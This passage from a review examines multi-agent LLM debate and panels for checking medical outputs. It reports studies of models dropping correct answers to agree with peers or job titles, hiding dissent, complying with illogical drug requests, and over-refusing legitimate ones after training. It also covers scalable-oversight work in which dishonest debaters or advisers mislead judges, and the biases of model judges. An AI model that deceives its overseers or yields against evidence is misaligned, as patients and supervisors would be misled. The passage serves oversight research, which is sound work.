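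A safety check would also need different rules for neutral votes. If all three specialists abstain, CAMP returns to the attending model's first judgement, even though none of them had the expertise to confirm it. If one specialist rejects a dangerous diagnosis for a good reason and the other two abstain, CAMP does the same without weighing the objection. Abstentions show the limits of the panel's knowledge, so a hospital should send such cases to a clinician.

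## When models give way to each other

A panel also loses a useful opinion when a model drops a correct answer because the others disagree. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) calls this sycophancy between models and defines it as agreement so excessive that a model puts harmony ahead of its task.

A model that changes its answer is not necessarily being sycophantic. In the chest-pain case, the defender should concede when the attacker cites the low pressure in the left arm, because a torn aorta explains that reading better than a heart attack does. It should not concede just because the attacker sounds certain, or because a third model sides with the attacker without giving a reason. Accuracy scores cannot distinguish these two kinds of change because, as *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) points out, deferring to a confident peer that happens to be right scores the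 same as a genuine correction. The transcript may not distinguish them either, because a model can settle on a revision before it writes its reasons.

### From pleasing users to agreeing with peers

Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* links this training to sycophancy towards users, since a model that assumes the user is right appears more helpful. In a debate, the other models' answers appear in the prompt, much as a user's opinion would, so this sycophancy plausibly extends to them. Experiments clearly show that models yield to other models, but they don't show that this training is the cause.

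The clearest medical example of models giving way involves users rather than other models. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) sent each of five models 50 requests that treated the brand name and generic name of one drug as two different drugs. Such a request might ask why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, which is acetaminophen. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini complied with all 50, and Llama 3 8B with 47. Llama 3 70B refused most often, in 21 cases. The same models could match the two names almost perfectly when asked directly, so ignorance does not explain their compliance.

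When told they could refuse and reminded to recall the facts first, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused 47 of the 50 requests and gave the right reason. Further training on 300 illogical requests had a larger effect on GPT-4o mini, which went from refusing 12 of 100 requests about cancer drugs that it had not seen in training to refusing all 100. But it also refused five of 20 legitimate requests. These models are old as of 2026, and newer ones may refuse more often. The trade-off matters for debate because a model trained to resist bad requests may also resist good objections.

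### Counting changes of mind in both directions

Whether discussion helps depends on two rates and on how many answers were right at the start. Let p be the share of answers that are right before the discussion, h the share of those that the models abandon, and g the share of wrong answers that they correct. Accuracy then changes by

g(1 − p) − hp

so discussion helps only if g/h is greater than p/(1 − p). If half the answers start out right, models need only correct wrong answers more readily than they abandon right ones. If 90% start out right, they must be more than nine times as ready to do so, and at 95% more than 19 times. A hospital that checks mostly correct drafts therefore needs models that change their minds very selectively.

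*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) illustrates how a model's initial accuracy affects how much its peers can change its error rate. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, a model endorsed false answers 14.2% of the time with no peers, 9.0% after reading only correct peers and 32.6% after reading only wrong ones. Wrong peers added 18.4 points while correct peers removed 5.2, because the model started with far more good answers to lose than false ones to fix. Proportionally, correct peers had the larger effect, eliminating about 37% of the false answers, while wrong peers made about 21% of the rest false.

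*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) measured resistance and receptivity in 23 open models. Resistance is how often a model keeps a right answer when its peers unanimously give a wrong one, and receptivity is how often it drops a wrong answer when they unanimously give the right one. When four peers gave the same wrong answer, models that had answered correctly alone switched to it on 22.8% of general-knowledge questions, 54.8% of hard science questions, and 71.0% of questions that required recalling a specific fact.

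Some of the correct answers that models gave up were lucky guesses. When Hussain and Nielbo counted only answers that a model had already kept against one wrong peer, models still gave up 14.7% on general knowledge and 34.4% on hard science. Models yielded most on subjects where they were least accurate and on facts they could not work out for themselves. That is discouraging for medical questions such as whether two drugs interact, because a model mostly has to remember the answers.

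### Peacemakers and troublemakers

Yao and colleagues' main measure, the disagreement collapse rate, covers debates in which the models disagree and at least one is right. Without a judge, it is the share of these debates that don't end with every model agreeing on the right answer. That includes debates in which the models still disagree at the end, so the measure overstates how often right answers disappear. With a judge, it is the share in which the judge chooses a wrong answer.

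The debates covered 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro and ran for up to five rounds. Working alone, Qwen3 32B scored 66.5% and Llama 3.3 70B scored 62.9%.

| Debaters | Accuracy, no judge | Collapse rate, no judge | Accuracy, with judge | Collapse rate, with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen | 66.6% | 62.7% | 71.1% | 45.8% |
| Two Llama | 62.0% | 62.1% | 65.6% | 36.8% |
| One of each | 65.8% | 55.3% | 72.3% | 41.6% |
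| Three Qwen | 72.1% | 31.7% | 72.8% | 36.4% |
| Three Llama | 65.2% | 36.6% | 66.3% | 31.3% |
| Two Qwen, one Llama | 73.0% | 27.5% | 74.2% | 36.8% |
| One Qwen, two Llama | 70.4% | 33.3% | 72.3% | 51.3% |

A judge helped pairs most, but with two copies of Qwen it did only slightly better than chance. The collapse rate was 45.8%, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin between the first answers when two models disagree and one is right. Groups of three did better than pairs without a judge, but a third model also makes a majority possible, and Yao and colleagues compared the groups with a single model, not with a vote on the first answers. Without a judge, all three kinds of pair scored below the best single model on a test of common sense, with collapse rates of 80% to 86%.

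GPT-5-mini rated how far each debater echoed the others, as a test of whether sycophancy caused the collapses. Debaters with higher ratings abandoned right answers more often, with a correlation of 0.90 on the common-sense test. But the two measures overlap, because GPT-5-mini's instructions were to look for answers that had changed to match the others. A debater that abandoned its answer was therefore likely to get a high rating anyway.

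A second experiment controlled agreeableness directly, using eight prompts that ranged from a "troublemaker", told to put accuracy first even if that meant disagreeing, to a "peacemaker", told to please the other models even if that made its answers less accurate. Among pairs of Qwen models, two peacemakers did worst on the common-sense test. A pair of one Qwen and one Llama did best when both were troublemakers, while a group of three did best with one peacemaker and two troublemakers. Yao and colleagues recommend a mixture because, they argue, at least one model has to be willing to accept a better answer.

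The evidence against stubbornness is weaker than the evidence against agreeableness. The best of 45 combinations raised the Qwen pair's score from 83.62% to 83.87%, but picking the highest of 45 scores will usually produce a gain of that size by luck. Both scores were below the 85.50% that a single Qwen achieved. A more useful finding is that debaters echoed each other least in the first round and more as the debate continued, so Yao and colleagues suggest stopping after two or three rounds.

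### Which groups of models lose right answers

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) compared a vote on the models' first answers with a vote after two rounds of cooperative debate. This comparison is a fairer test of what the discussion adds. The experiment used 100 questions from each of three sets and was repeated five times. The table gives the vote's accuracy before and after debate for six of the ten groups.

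| Group | Common sense | General knowledge | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o mini | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| Three Llama 3.1 8B | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| Three Mistral 7B | 44.4% → 39.4% | 33.6% → 24.4% | 43.6% → 46.4% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4% → 46.8% | 40.0% → 28.0% | 61.0% → 64.8% |
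| One of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |

Debate lowered accuracy on common-sense questions in all ten groups, though several of the losses were small enough to be due to chance. Llama groups lost more when they included a weaker model. A group of three Llamas lost about four points on each set, while a group of two Llamas and a Mistral lost about seven or eight. When two copies of GPT-4o mini, the strongest model, debated with one weaker model, their general-knowledge score fell by only 1.6 or 2.0 points, depending on the weaker model. Debate did the least harm in mathematics, perhaps because a debater can check a calculation.

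More models changed from a right answer to a wrong one than from a wrong answer to a right one. A model was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other model in the group shared it, and models that had held out in the first round were more likely to give way in the second. These results weaken the hope that debate will preserve a correct observation that only one model made.

Wynn and colleagues then tried to give the models a stronger incentive to answer correctly, with a prompt that promised a payoff for each correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, and told them to maximise their total. Switches from correct to wrong answers did not clearly decrease, and in many cases they increased. Like an assigned side, the payoff exists only in the prompt, and the instruction does not tell a model how to find the right answer. If a model treats its peers' agreement as good evidence, trying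 harder to be right may lead it to follow them more often.

### Yielding in medical teams

*Agents Catching Agents* (Cajas Ordóñez, Munnangi and colleagues, 2026) planted wrong answers in simulated medical teams to see whether another member would adopt them. The members were Gemini 2.5 Flash and its lighter version. When two peers gave the same wrong answer to a medical exam question, without any argument, the model under test adopted it in 15 of 40 cases. In 12 of those 15, it had been right on its own. One peer with an arbitrary wrong answer had no effect across 20 cases, so the model seems to have been swayed mostly by the agreement between the two peers.

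A peer's tone also mattered. The model adopted a wrong answer in 42% of 100 cases when a peer stated it confidently and 14% when the peer hedged. Hussain and Nielbo found that peers who stressed their certainty persuaded models less often than peers who simply stated an answer (18.6% versus 22.8% on general knowledge). The findings may be compatible, because the first experiment compared confidence with hedging and the second compared insistence with a plain statement. Hedging may reduce a peer's influence even if insistence doesn't increase it. This explanation is tentative because the two experiments also used different models.

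Yielding was more common on chest X-rays. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues showed a model 150 unaltered films that each contained a medical support device and asked whether the device was there. On its own, the model answered correctly for 143 of them. After two peers introduced as senior radiologists denied the device's presence, the model agreed with them on 85 of those 143 films. The device was visible in the image throughout, so a model can abandon a correct answer even when it has access to the evidence.

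Experiments with planted peers show that models can give way, but not how often they do so in a working system. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses MedAgentAudit to estimate how often such failures occur. The team defined ten kinds of failure from 720 logs, then had an auditing model look for them in 14,400 runs of six medical systems. Medical experts who checked a sample rejected 48 of the 200 failures the auditor had reported, so the rates are approximate.

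In 98% of cases, models repeated their initial views during the discussion instead of returning to the evidence. Deference did more damage later, when a system combined the opinions into one answer. In 29% of cases, the combining step believed a model on the basis of its assigned specialty alone. In 5%, the system kept the majority's wrong answer even though a model had the right one. The system made this second error in under 4% of first-round decisions but 17% to 19% of later ones. Disputed cases probably make up more of the later rounds, so the extra discussion may not explain the whole increase.

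Two of the audited cases show why no simple rule about which model to believe will work. In the first, two specialist models gave one reading of a pelvic CT scan, but the system followed the model labelled a radiologist, which gave another, without rechecking the image. In the second, a radiology model correctly identified that the fluid-filled spaces of the brain were enlarged, but the system sided with two other models that judged them normal. The system gave too much weight to a job title in the first case and to the majority in the second, although the scan was available to settle the question in both.

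The same audit found agreements that concealed disputes. Three specialists chose the same answer about a cancer, but each used a different rule for staging the lymph nodes, and at least some of those rules were incompatible. The model that combined their opinions described this as a difference in terminology. A clinician who saw only the unanimous answer would have no reason to look further.

### Why an assigned side does not prevent yielding

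A model told to argue for a diagnosis has a reason to keep defending it, which a model on a cooperative team lacks. In Prasad and Nguyen's study, debaters grew more confident of winning with every speech, which shows how strong this effect can be. But the assignment is only an instruction in the prompt, and it competes with everything the opponent writes. Hussain and Nielbo cite an earlier study by Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney in which models under peer pressure failed to maintain the personas they had been playing.

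The closest medical test is another experiment by Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, on 120 hard exam questions. With no instruction about how to treat its peers, the model adopted their wrong answer 64% of the time. When the prompt framed the task as a critical review, the rate fell to 12%. The same change reduced the rate from 74% to 28% on another set of exam questions and from 72% to 37% on questions about X-ray reports. Telling a model to be critical clearly helps, but the model still adopted some wrong answers in all three tests. Reviewing critically is also not quite the same as defending an answer, and these experiments did not compare the two.

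A wrongful concession could happen easily in the second version of the chest-pain case, where the man has an ordinary heart attack. The attacker repeats in the second round that nobody has imaged the aorta, and the defender concedes the point and agrees that heparin should wait. The judge sees that both models agree and may withhold a treatment the patient needs. A concession should therefore meet the same standard as an objection, with the defender naming the finding that led it to concede. In the original case it could cite the finding in the left arm, but here it has nothing to cite, because the attacker only repeated that the scan was missing.

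A judge should also see the defender's opening argument next to its last one. If the conclusion changed without a change in the evidence, the case should go to a clinician. Judges on a panel can also give way to each other when they read each other's verdicts, so panels that work this way need a similar record.

### Private answers, hidden names and a planted dissenter

Instructions to stand firm usually make a model less willing to accept corrections. Hussain and Nielbo tested five prompts that required an immediate answer, and every one that clearly increased resistance also reduced receptivity. The strongest, which asked the model to reflect on its answer, raised resistance on general knowledge by 7.9 points and lowered receptivity by 15.3. They wrote one of the prompts themselves to avoid this trade-off, but it also reduced receptivity. The critical-review wording in the medical experiment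 may have the same problem, since the reported reductions cover only cases where the peers were wrong.

The exception was asking a model to work through the question before answering, which raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6 on subjects such as mathematics and physics, where the model could derive the answer. It had no clear effect on either measure for subjects that depend on recall. Calculating a drug dose from a patient's weight resembles the first kind of question, while remembering whether the drug is safe in pregnancy resembles the second. For recall questions, a reference source would be a better safeguard than more reasoning, though Hussain and Nielbo did not test one.

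Recording each model's answer before it sees the others' gives a baseline for counting how often models change their answers. In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) also asked models for a private answer in every round, telling them that nobody would see it. Comparing the two sets of answers shows when a model states the majority's answer in public but gives a different one in private.

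Their mathematical model describes when a small correct minority can win over the rest. Let c be the chance that a model which disagrees with the majority hides its disagreement, and a the chance that it then adopts the majority's answer privately as well. Let γ be the net rate at which openly stated disagreement corrects answers, meaning the rate of corrections minus the rate of new mistakes. The minority grows if (1 − c)γ is greater than ca, or in other words if

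c < γ / (γ + a)

With γ at 0.6 and a at 0.5, a group can recover from a wrong majority as long as models hide fewer than about 55% of their disagreements. If a rises to 0.9, the limit drops to 40%.

Telling the models to answer honestly reduced hidden disagreement and increased the benefit of discussion, while telling them to value cohesion did the opposite. Models hid their disagreement most on a medical test in which each had a few of the clues. Even the decisive clue in that test was weak compared with the case description that all the models had read, as an isolated sign often is in a real patient.

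Switching reasoning off made discussion more useful. Reasoning models more often privately adopted the majority's answer, and they tended to share the evidence that supported their own choice. Hussain and Nielbo found that reasoning helped when a model could work out the answer by itself. Some models in these groups lacked the clues to do that, which may explain the different result. The private answers are only measurements, and Mansuri and colleagues do not treat them as a model's real beliefs.

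Questioning a model privately after a discussion can also reveal whether it gave way to its peers. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues' "referee" repeats the question without the discussion and flags the model if it publicly adopted its peers' answer but privately gives another. On two sets of X-rays, it caught 79% and 75% of the adoptions and wrongly flagged 13% and 21% of the other cases. A judge that read only the discussion did well on written questions but flagged almost every case in the first X-ray set, because it had no access to the images. A flag from the referee indicates that the peers changed the model's answer, but not necessarily for the worse. The referee flagged 7 of the 65 exam cases in which both peers were right, and some of those may have been sound corrections.

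Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, removed the labels that tell a model which answers are its own and which are its peers', so the labels could no longer affect how much weight it gave each answer. Without this change, models gave in to their peers far more often than they clung to their own answers. Removing titles should also reduce deference to a model labelled a radiologist. But models can still see the number of votes, and the 15 adoptions in 40 exam cases came from peers who offered only a matching answer.

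*Silence is Not Consensus* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dissenter for teams of medical models, called the Catfish Agent after the story that a catfish in a tank keeps sardines active. When the team agrees without discussion, the agent challenges its reasoning, more forcefully if the agreement is strong. In two earlier medical systems, teams answered 61% to 89% of hard questions without meaningful discussion.

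With GPT-4o in every role, adding the Catfish Agent raised accuracy on hard MedQA questions from 36% to 50%. A version that did not adjust its tone reached 45%. On medium-difficulty questions, where a team could fall silent, it did so in 6 of 35 cases with the agent and 21 of 34 without it. The accuracy gain is large, but the team started with few right answers to lose. At 36% accuracy, discussion helps if the models correct wrong answers just over half as readily as they abandon right ones, but on drafts that are 95% correct, the same dissenter could easily do harm. The agent also uses extra model calls, which the team without it did not get.

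Hussain and Nielbo's results suggest that the content of dissent matters more than its presence. On general knowledge questions, one peer with the right answer reduced how often models yielded to a wrong majority from 22.8% to 15.3%. A devil's advocate that offered a second wrong answer had no clear effect. The Catfish Agent has a better chance of helping because it raises specific medical objections, but it has no access to the right answer either.

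The Catfish Agent's influence can also be brief. In one of Wang, Yan and colleagues' examples, a team recommended dapagliflozin, which protects the kidneys, for a woman with kidney disease. The agent objected that this did not address her blood pressure, and the team switched to amlodipine. When the next team received the report, the agent chose not to intervene, and the recommendation went back to dapagliflozin.

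## The judge: when hearing both sides helps and when it misleads

An objection protects a patient only if the judge recognizes that it is sound and acts on it. In 17 of the 100 failed debates that Li and colleagues sorted by hand, a model had given the right answer, but the final step selected a different one. Hearing both sides may help a judge decide better than it would from a single answer, but a wrong argument could also persuade the judge.

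### Why a weak judge might be enough

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems with more knowledge than their supervisors. Its central claim is that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a debater's best strategy for winning is to tell the truth, and the judge only has to follow the argument until it reaches a point simple enough to check.

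"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska debater objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali debater replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. A judge who had never thought about passports now has one small fact to check. The exchange follows only one of a vast number of possible lines of argument, but if both sides always choose their best reply, that line is good evidence about the rest. Similarly, a novice at Go can tell which of two experts is winning by letting them finish the game and counting the score.

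Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory they take to solve, makes this idea precise. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, which means its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, such a program can solve the problems in the class P. If one adviser gives it a solution to check, it can handle the larger class NP. If two debaters play perfectly for a polynomial number of turns, it can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the calculation takes.

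The debate method for counting prime numbers would also work on a drug chart. Suppose the defender states how much morphine a patient received over 1,024 recorded doses, and the attacker says the total is wrong. The defender must then give a total for each half of the list, and the judge checks that the two add up to the original. If they do but the original is wrong, at least one half is wrong too, and the attacker picks a wrong half to divide next. After ten halvings a single dose remains, and the judge looks it up. The judge has done ten additions and read one entry out of 1,024. If the original total was right, a truthful defender wins whichever halves the attacker picks.

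### Where the proof stops applying to patients

The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power who always give the best reply, and a judge who never errs on the final simple point. Irving and colleagues call the proof an analogy and leave it to experiments to show how closely real models and people meet these assumptions.

With patients, the main difficulty is that facts are missing. Debaters may show the judge evidence it has not seen, but the evidence must exist and they must be unable to fake it. In the chest-pain case, a judge can settle a dispute about the blood pressure in the man's left arm because it is in the record, but the judge cannot settle one about the state of his aorta, which is not in the record and requires a scan.

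The best outcome is then for a debater to admit, with good reason, that the question has no answer yet. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward this admission if the debater can defend it against the other side. The attacker cannot prove that the man has a dissection, but it can show that the record leaves a serious chance of one. In the version with ordinary pain and a risk score of 0, the same argument should lose, because the attacker can point only to the missing scan. Some uncertainty always remains, so a judge that always accepted this argument would never approve anything.

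Diagnosis also tends to combine several weak pieces of evidence, so the original rules suit it badly. They let a debater win by exposing one flaw in the opponent's case. This is fair when each step depends on the one before, but a diagnosis based on five findings may still be right if one of them is wrong. Irving and colleagues suggest making debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an attacker can exploit a weak point only if the defender has overstated it. Predictions about a patient's future are harder, because a dishonest debater can describe a course of events in which every step is plausible but the whole is extremely unlikely. The 2018 paper leaves open how to expose this.

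In the original proposal, debaters choose their own answers and may agree with each other, so neither has to defend a falsehood, whereas a medical attacker often has to oppose a correct draft. The proposal also uses debate to train models, which can then answer without debating. Medical systems instead hold a debate on each case, using models that get their roles from a prompt. The argument that honesty is the winning strategy therefore gives little assurance about how those models will behave.

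The 2018 paper's one experiment used images of handwritten digits. A program had to identify the digit from six bright pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name its false digit at the start, and 74.4% if it didn't. This is a reason to make a medical attacker name its rival diagnosis early.

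Most of the lies that still succeeded were claims that another digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect the reason is that players could reveal only bright pixels, so an honest player could not point to the dark space where an 8 would have a stroke. Similarly, a defender working from a summary that omits normal findings cannot point to them as evidence.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

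A wrong argument can also win because neither side can locate the mistake. Suppose a defender uses 20 linked claims about absorption, liver enzymes and the kidneys to argue that two drugs are safe together. The attacker has good reason to doubt the conclusion, perhaps because similar combinations have harmed patients, but every claim looks plausible and the attacker cannot tell which is false. The defender may not know either. If the judge accepts every argument in which nobody can find a flaw, it will approve the unsafe combination. If it rejects an argument whenever the attacker insists that there must be a flaw, the attacker can defeat any long argument, including a correct one. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 after it arose unplanned in experiments.

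One solution is to make debaters write out the whole argument in a form a person could check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proves that, under such rules, the side with the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even when its computing time is limited. But if debaters answered every possible objection to a treatment in advance, their argument would be far longer than the draft it supported, and the judge would lose the benefit of examining only the disputed point.

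Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the debate short by giving the opponent an easier job. One model, the prover, breaks its case into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true and does not have to find the false one. The prover then picks one of these probabilities and argues that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If the prover cannot show that any of the probabilities is wrong, the estimator wins.

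In the drug example, suppose all 20 claims have to be true and the estimator rates each at 95%. If the claims are independent, the chance that they all hold is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. If the prover could justify 99% for each claim, the chance would be 82%. This argument is fragile because a change of four percentage points in each estimate reverses the verdict, and a fragile argument loses even when it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues guarantee success only for honest provers whose arguments are stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of individual claims have little effect on the conclusion.

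The case for scanning the man with chest pain is much more stable, because abrupt, tearing pain is enough to justify the scan even if one blood pressure reading is in doubt.

Under the theorem's conditions, an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover with a similar amount of computation, even when the argument is unstable. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability. The theorem applies to players trained to win this particular game. It gives designers a reason to distrust long chains of claims, but they cannot use it to predict how often a medical judge would be fooled.

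### Reading tests with a hidden story

The early experiments made the judge weaker than the debaters by hiding a short science-fiction story from the judge, who had to answer a two-choice question about it. The debaters could read the whole story, argued for opposite answers and revealed short quotations. In consultancy, the judge instead heard a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position. A good medical model, however, is wrong far less often than that adviser.

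Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had people judge debates between human debaters, many from a university debating team, and debates between copies of GPT-4. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had models debate, with both people and models as judges. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained Llama 3 8B, a small model, to win debates before a model judge.

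| Experiment | Debaters or advisers | Judge | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy with consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 88% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Model | 76% | 54% |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Model | 77% | 68% |

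In the 2023 experiment, GPT-4's debates gave judges no advantage, partly because it quoted less of the story than people did and often repeated itself. It was also worse than people at misleading judges. When GPT-4 argued alone for the wrong answer, judges chose that answer 13% of the time, compared with 40% when the adviser was human.

Michael and colleagues also sorted the judges' errors into overlapping categories. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest adviser, a problem that an opposing debater should solve. But in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had not used important evidence, and in 38% the judge missed a clear argument. In 25%, the judge stopped after one round, before the sides could answer each other.

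Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive lone advisers made it less accurate. They were testing whether more capable models would be better at misleading judges, and they made the models more persuasive by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most persuasive. Training had a similar effect in Arnesen and colleagues' experiment, where the judge was four percentage points more accurate with fully trained debaters than with the same model at the start of that training. The fully trained debaters also quoted almost twice as much of the story.

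The debaters' replies to each other seem to have contributed little. Arnesen and colleagues also showed the judge two one-sided arguments together, written by advisers who never saw each other's work. The judge was right 75% of the time, only two percentage points less than with a debate. One-round debates, in which neither debater can reply, did as well as two-round ones. Elasky and colleagues found that almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. A hospital could therefore try asking for the best case for a draft and the best case against it, without having the models reply to each other.

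All these results depend on the judge lacking a text that the debaters have. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) tested model judges on other kinds of task. When the judge was somewhat weaker than the debaters, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer unaided. This result may be the better guide for medicine, where the judge can usually read the same record as the debaters and is more likely to lack knowledge or reasoning ability.

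### Lay judges and claims about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested human judges on health claims. They recruited 68 people online, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptical of those views. They chose 121 hard-to-judge claims that experts had checked against journal articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer bacteria and viral particles than surgical masks do.

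In each session, the judge first answered true or false and gave a confidence rating. The judge then took part in three rounds of either debate between two copies of GPT-4o or consultancy with one copy, which argued for a randomly assigned side. The models could cite reference sources, and the judge could question the models before answering again. There were 448 sessions of each kind, lasting about 11 minutes on average.

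| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Judges were about ten points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. The difference was largest among judges with mainstream views. Among sceptics, consultancy helped too, and debate's 4.7-point advantage could be due to chance.

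In the mainstream group, debate's whole advantage over consultancy came from making judges less likely to abandon right answers. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. The published figures imply that they corrected a wrong answer in about 15% of sessions under both procedures.

Debate also gave judges a better sense of when they might be wrong. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, which averages a squared penalty like the one in the attackers' scoring rule described earlier. Lower scores are better, and judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. But someone who always answered "50%" would score 0.25, so even after debate the judges' confidence was only slightly informative.

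The average for consultancy combines honest and dishonest advice, which had opposite effects on judges' accuracy. The published figures imply that accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the adviser argued for the correct answer and fell from 61% to 37% when it argued for the wrong one. If the adviser were a model defending its own draft, these judges would accept 84% of correct drafts and reject 37% of wrong ones. A debate always includes both sides, so both figures would be about 70%, assuming that judges do equally well whichever side is right.

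In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs with 50 errors, debate would catch 35 of the errors and consultancy 19. But debate would also reject about 284 correct outputs, compared with 153 for consultancy. Consultancy, with its single adviser, would be more accurate overall whenever that adviser was right more than about 70% of the time, as a useful medical model would be. Debate is the better choice only if catching more errors is worth the extra false alarms. Neither procedure would be usable at these rates, though clinicians judging ordinary drafts should do better than lay people judging claims chosen for their difficulty.

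The study also had no group that read the reference sources without an adviser. Some of the improvement after debate may therefore have come from seeing evidence for both answers, and the argument itself may have added little, as in Arnesen and colleagues' comparison.

None of these experiments had clinicians judge real patients' cases. Clinicians know far more about medicine than these judges did, so an eloquent but wrong argument might sway them less. But they also have less time, and judging 20 debates at 11 minutes each would take three hours and 40 minutes.

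### When the judge is a model

A model can judge without taking up a clinician's time. In the COVID-19 study, GPT-4o was right after 69.8% of debates, about as often as the human judges. Yet it gave the same verdict as the human judge in only 67.9% of debates, so in nearly a third one was right and the other wrong. Giving the model a persona that matched a human judge's background and beliefs raised its accuracy to as much as 78.5%.

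Answer order and argument length can also affect a model judge's verdict, though neither has anything to do with the truth of an argument. Khan and colleagues found that swapping the order of the two answers could change the verdict, most often with the weaker GPT-3.5. When a swap reversed GPT-4 Turbo's verdict, the model was still more than 98% confident in about a quarter of cases, so high confidence did not rule out this bias. Debaters who wrote 300 words also tended to beat those who wrote 100. The researchers therefore judged every debate in both orders and limited the length of the arguments.

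A confident tone may sway a judge, as it swayed the models in Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues' medical teams. Judges can also be too trusting. Khan and colleagues' judges sometimes believed quotations that a checking tool had marked as unverified, despite instructions not to. Before Arnesen and colleagues trained their judge on human verdicts, it sided with a lone adviser 72% of the time, even though the adviser was right only half the time.

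These judges date from 2024, and newer models may be less biased. A hospital can easily check its own judge by making changes that should not alter the verdict, such as swapping the order of the arguments, padding one of them with words that add no evidence, or rewriting it in a more confident tone.

The judge's instructions can also affect its accuracy. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small models as judges of whether answers to mathematics, science and general questions were correct. Telling Llama 3.1 8B to be lenient cut its accuracy from 86.8% to 76.6%, because it accepted wrong answers with plausible reasoning. Telling Phi-4-mini to be strict cut its accuracy from 87.6% to 75.7% when it reasoned at length, because it rejected correct answers. In a medical check, the first change would let errors through and the second would raise false alarms. The instructions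 barely affected the two strongest judges when they gave quick verdicts.

Reasoning before giving a verdict can make a judge more accurate on some tasks and less accurate on others. On a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5 3B was right 96.0% of the time when it gave a one-word verdict and 85.5% when it reasoned first. Laddha and colleagues found that it tended to follow the steps of the answer it was judging and accept their conclusion. But on questions about what a pronoun refers to, reasoning raised Qwen3 4B's accuracy from 71.4% to 94.6%. A judge checking a drug dose should probably calculate the dose itself before it reads the defender's working.

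### A judge that cannot see the record

BLUEmed's judge does not see the clinical note, much as judges in the reading tests did not see the story. Those tests suggest that hiding the record from a model judge is a mistake. Khan and colleagues' model judge was right 75.6% of the time after a debate and 92.5% of the time when it could read the story. Researchers hid the story to imitate a judge weaker than the debaters, and a hospital has no such reason to hide a record.

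Debate raised accuracy by 28 points over answering unaided for both people and the model judge, but people came closer than the model to the accuracy of a full reading. People who judged debates without seeing the story were right 88% of the time, close to the 89% that readers with the full text and no time limit had scored on a similar set of questions. Debate may therefore be more useful to a clinician who has no time to read a long record than to a model that can read all of it.

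A judge that cannot see the record depends on accurate quotations from it. Khan and colleagues gave debaters a tool that marked a quotation as verified only if it matched the story exactly. Judges were less accurate without quotations, because the debater on the wrong side could invent a version of events that supported its answer. A medical system could check quotations from the record in the same way. But an exact quotation can still mislead if the debater leaves out the next line, and the tool cannot show that a finding is absent from the record.

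### Panels that argue among themselves

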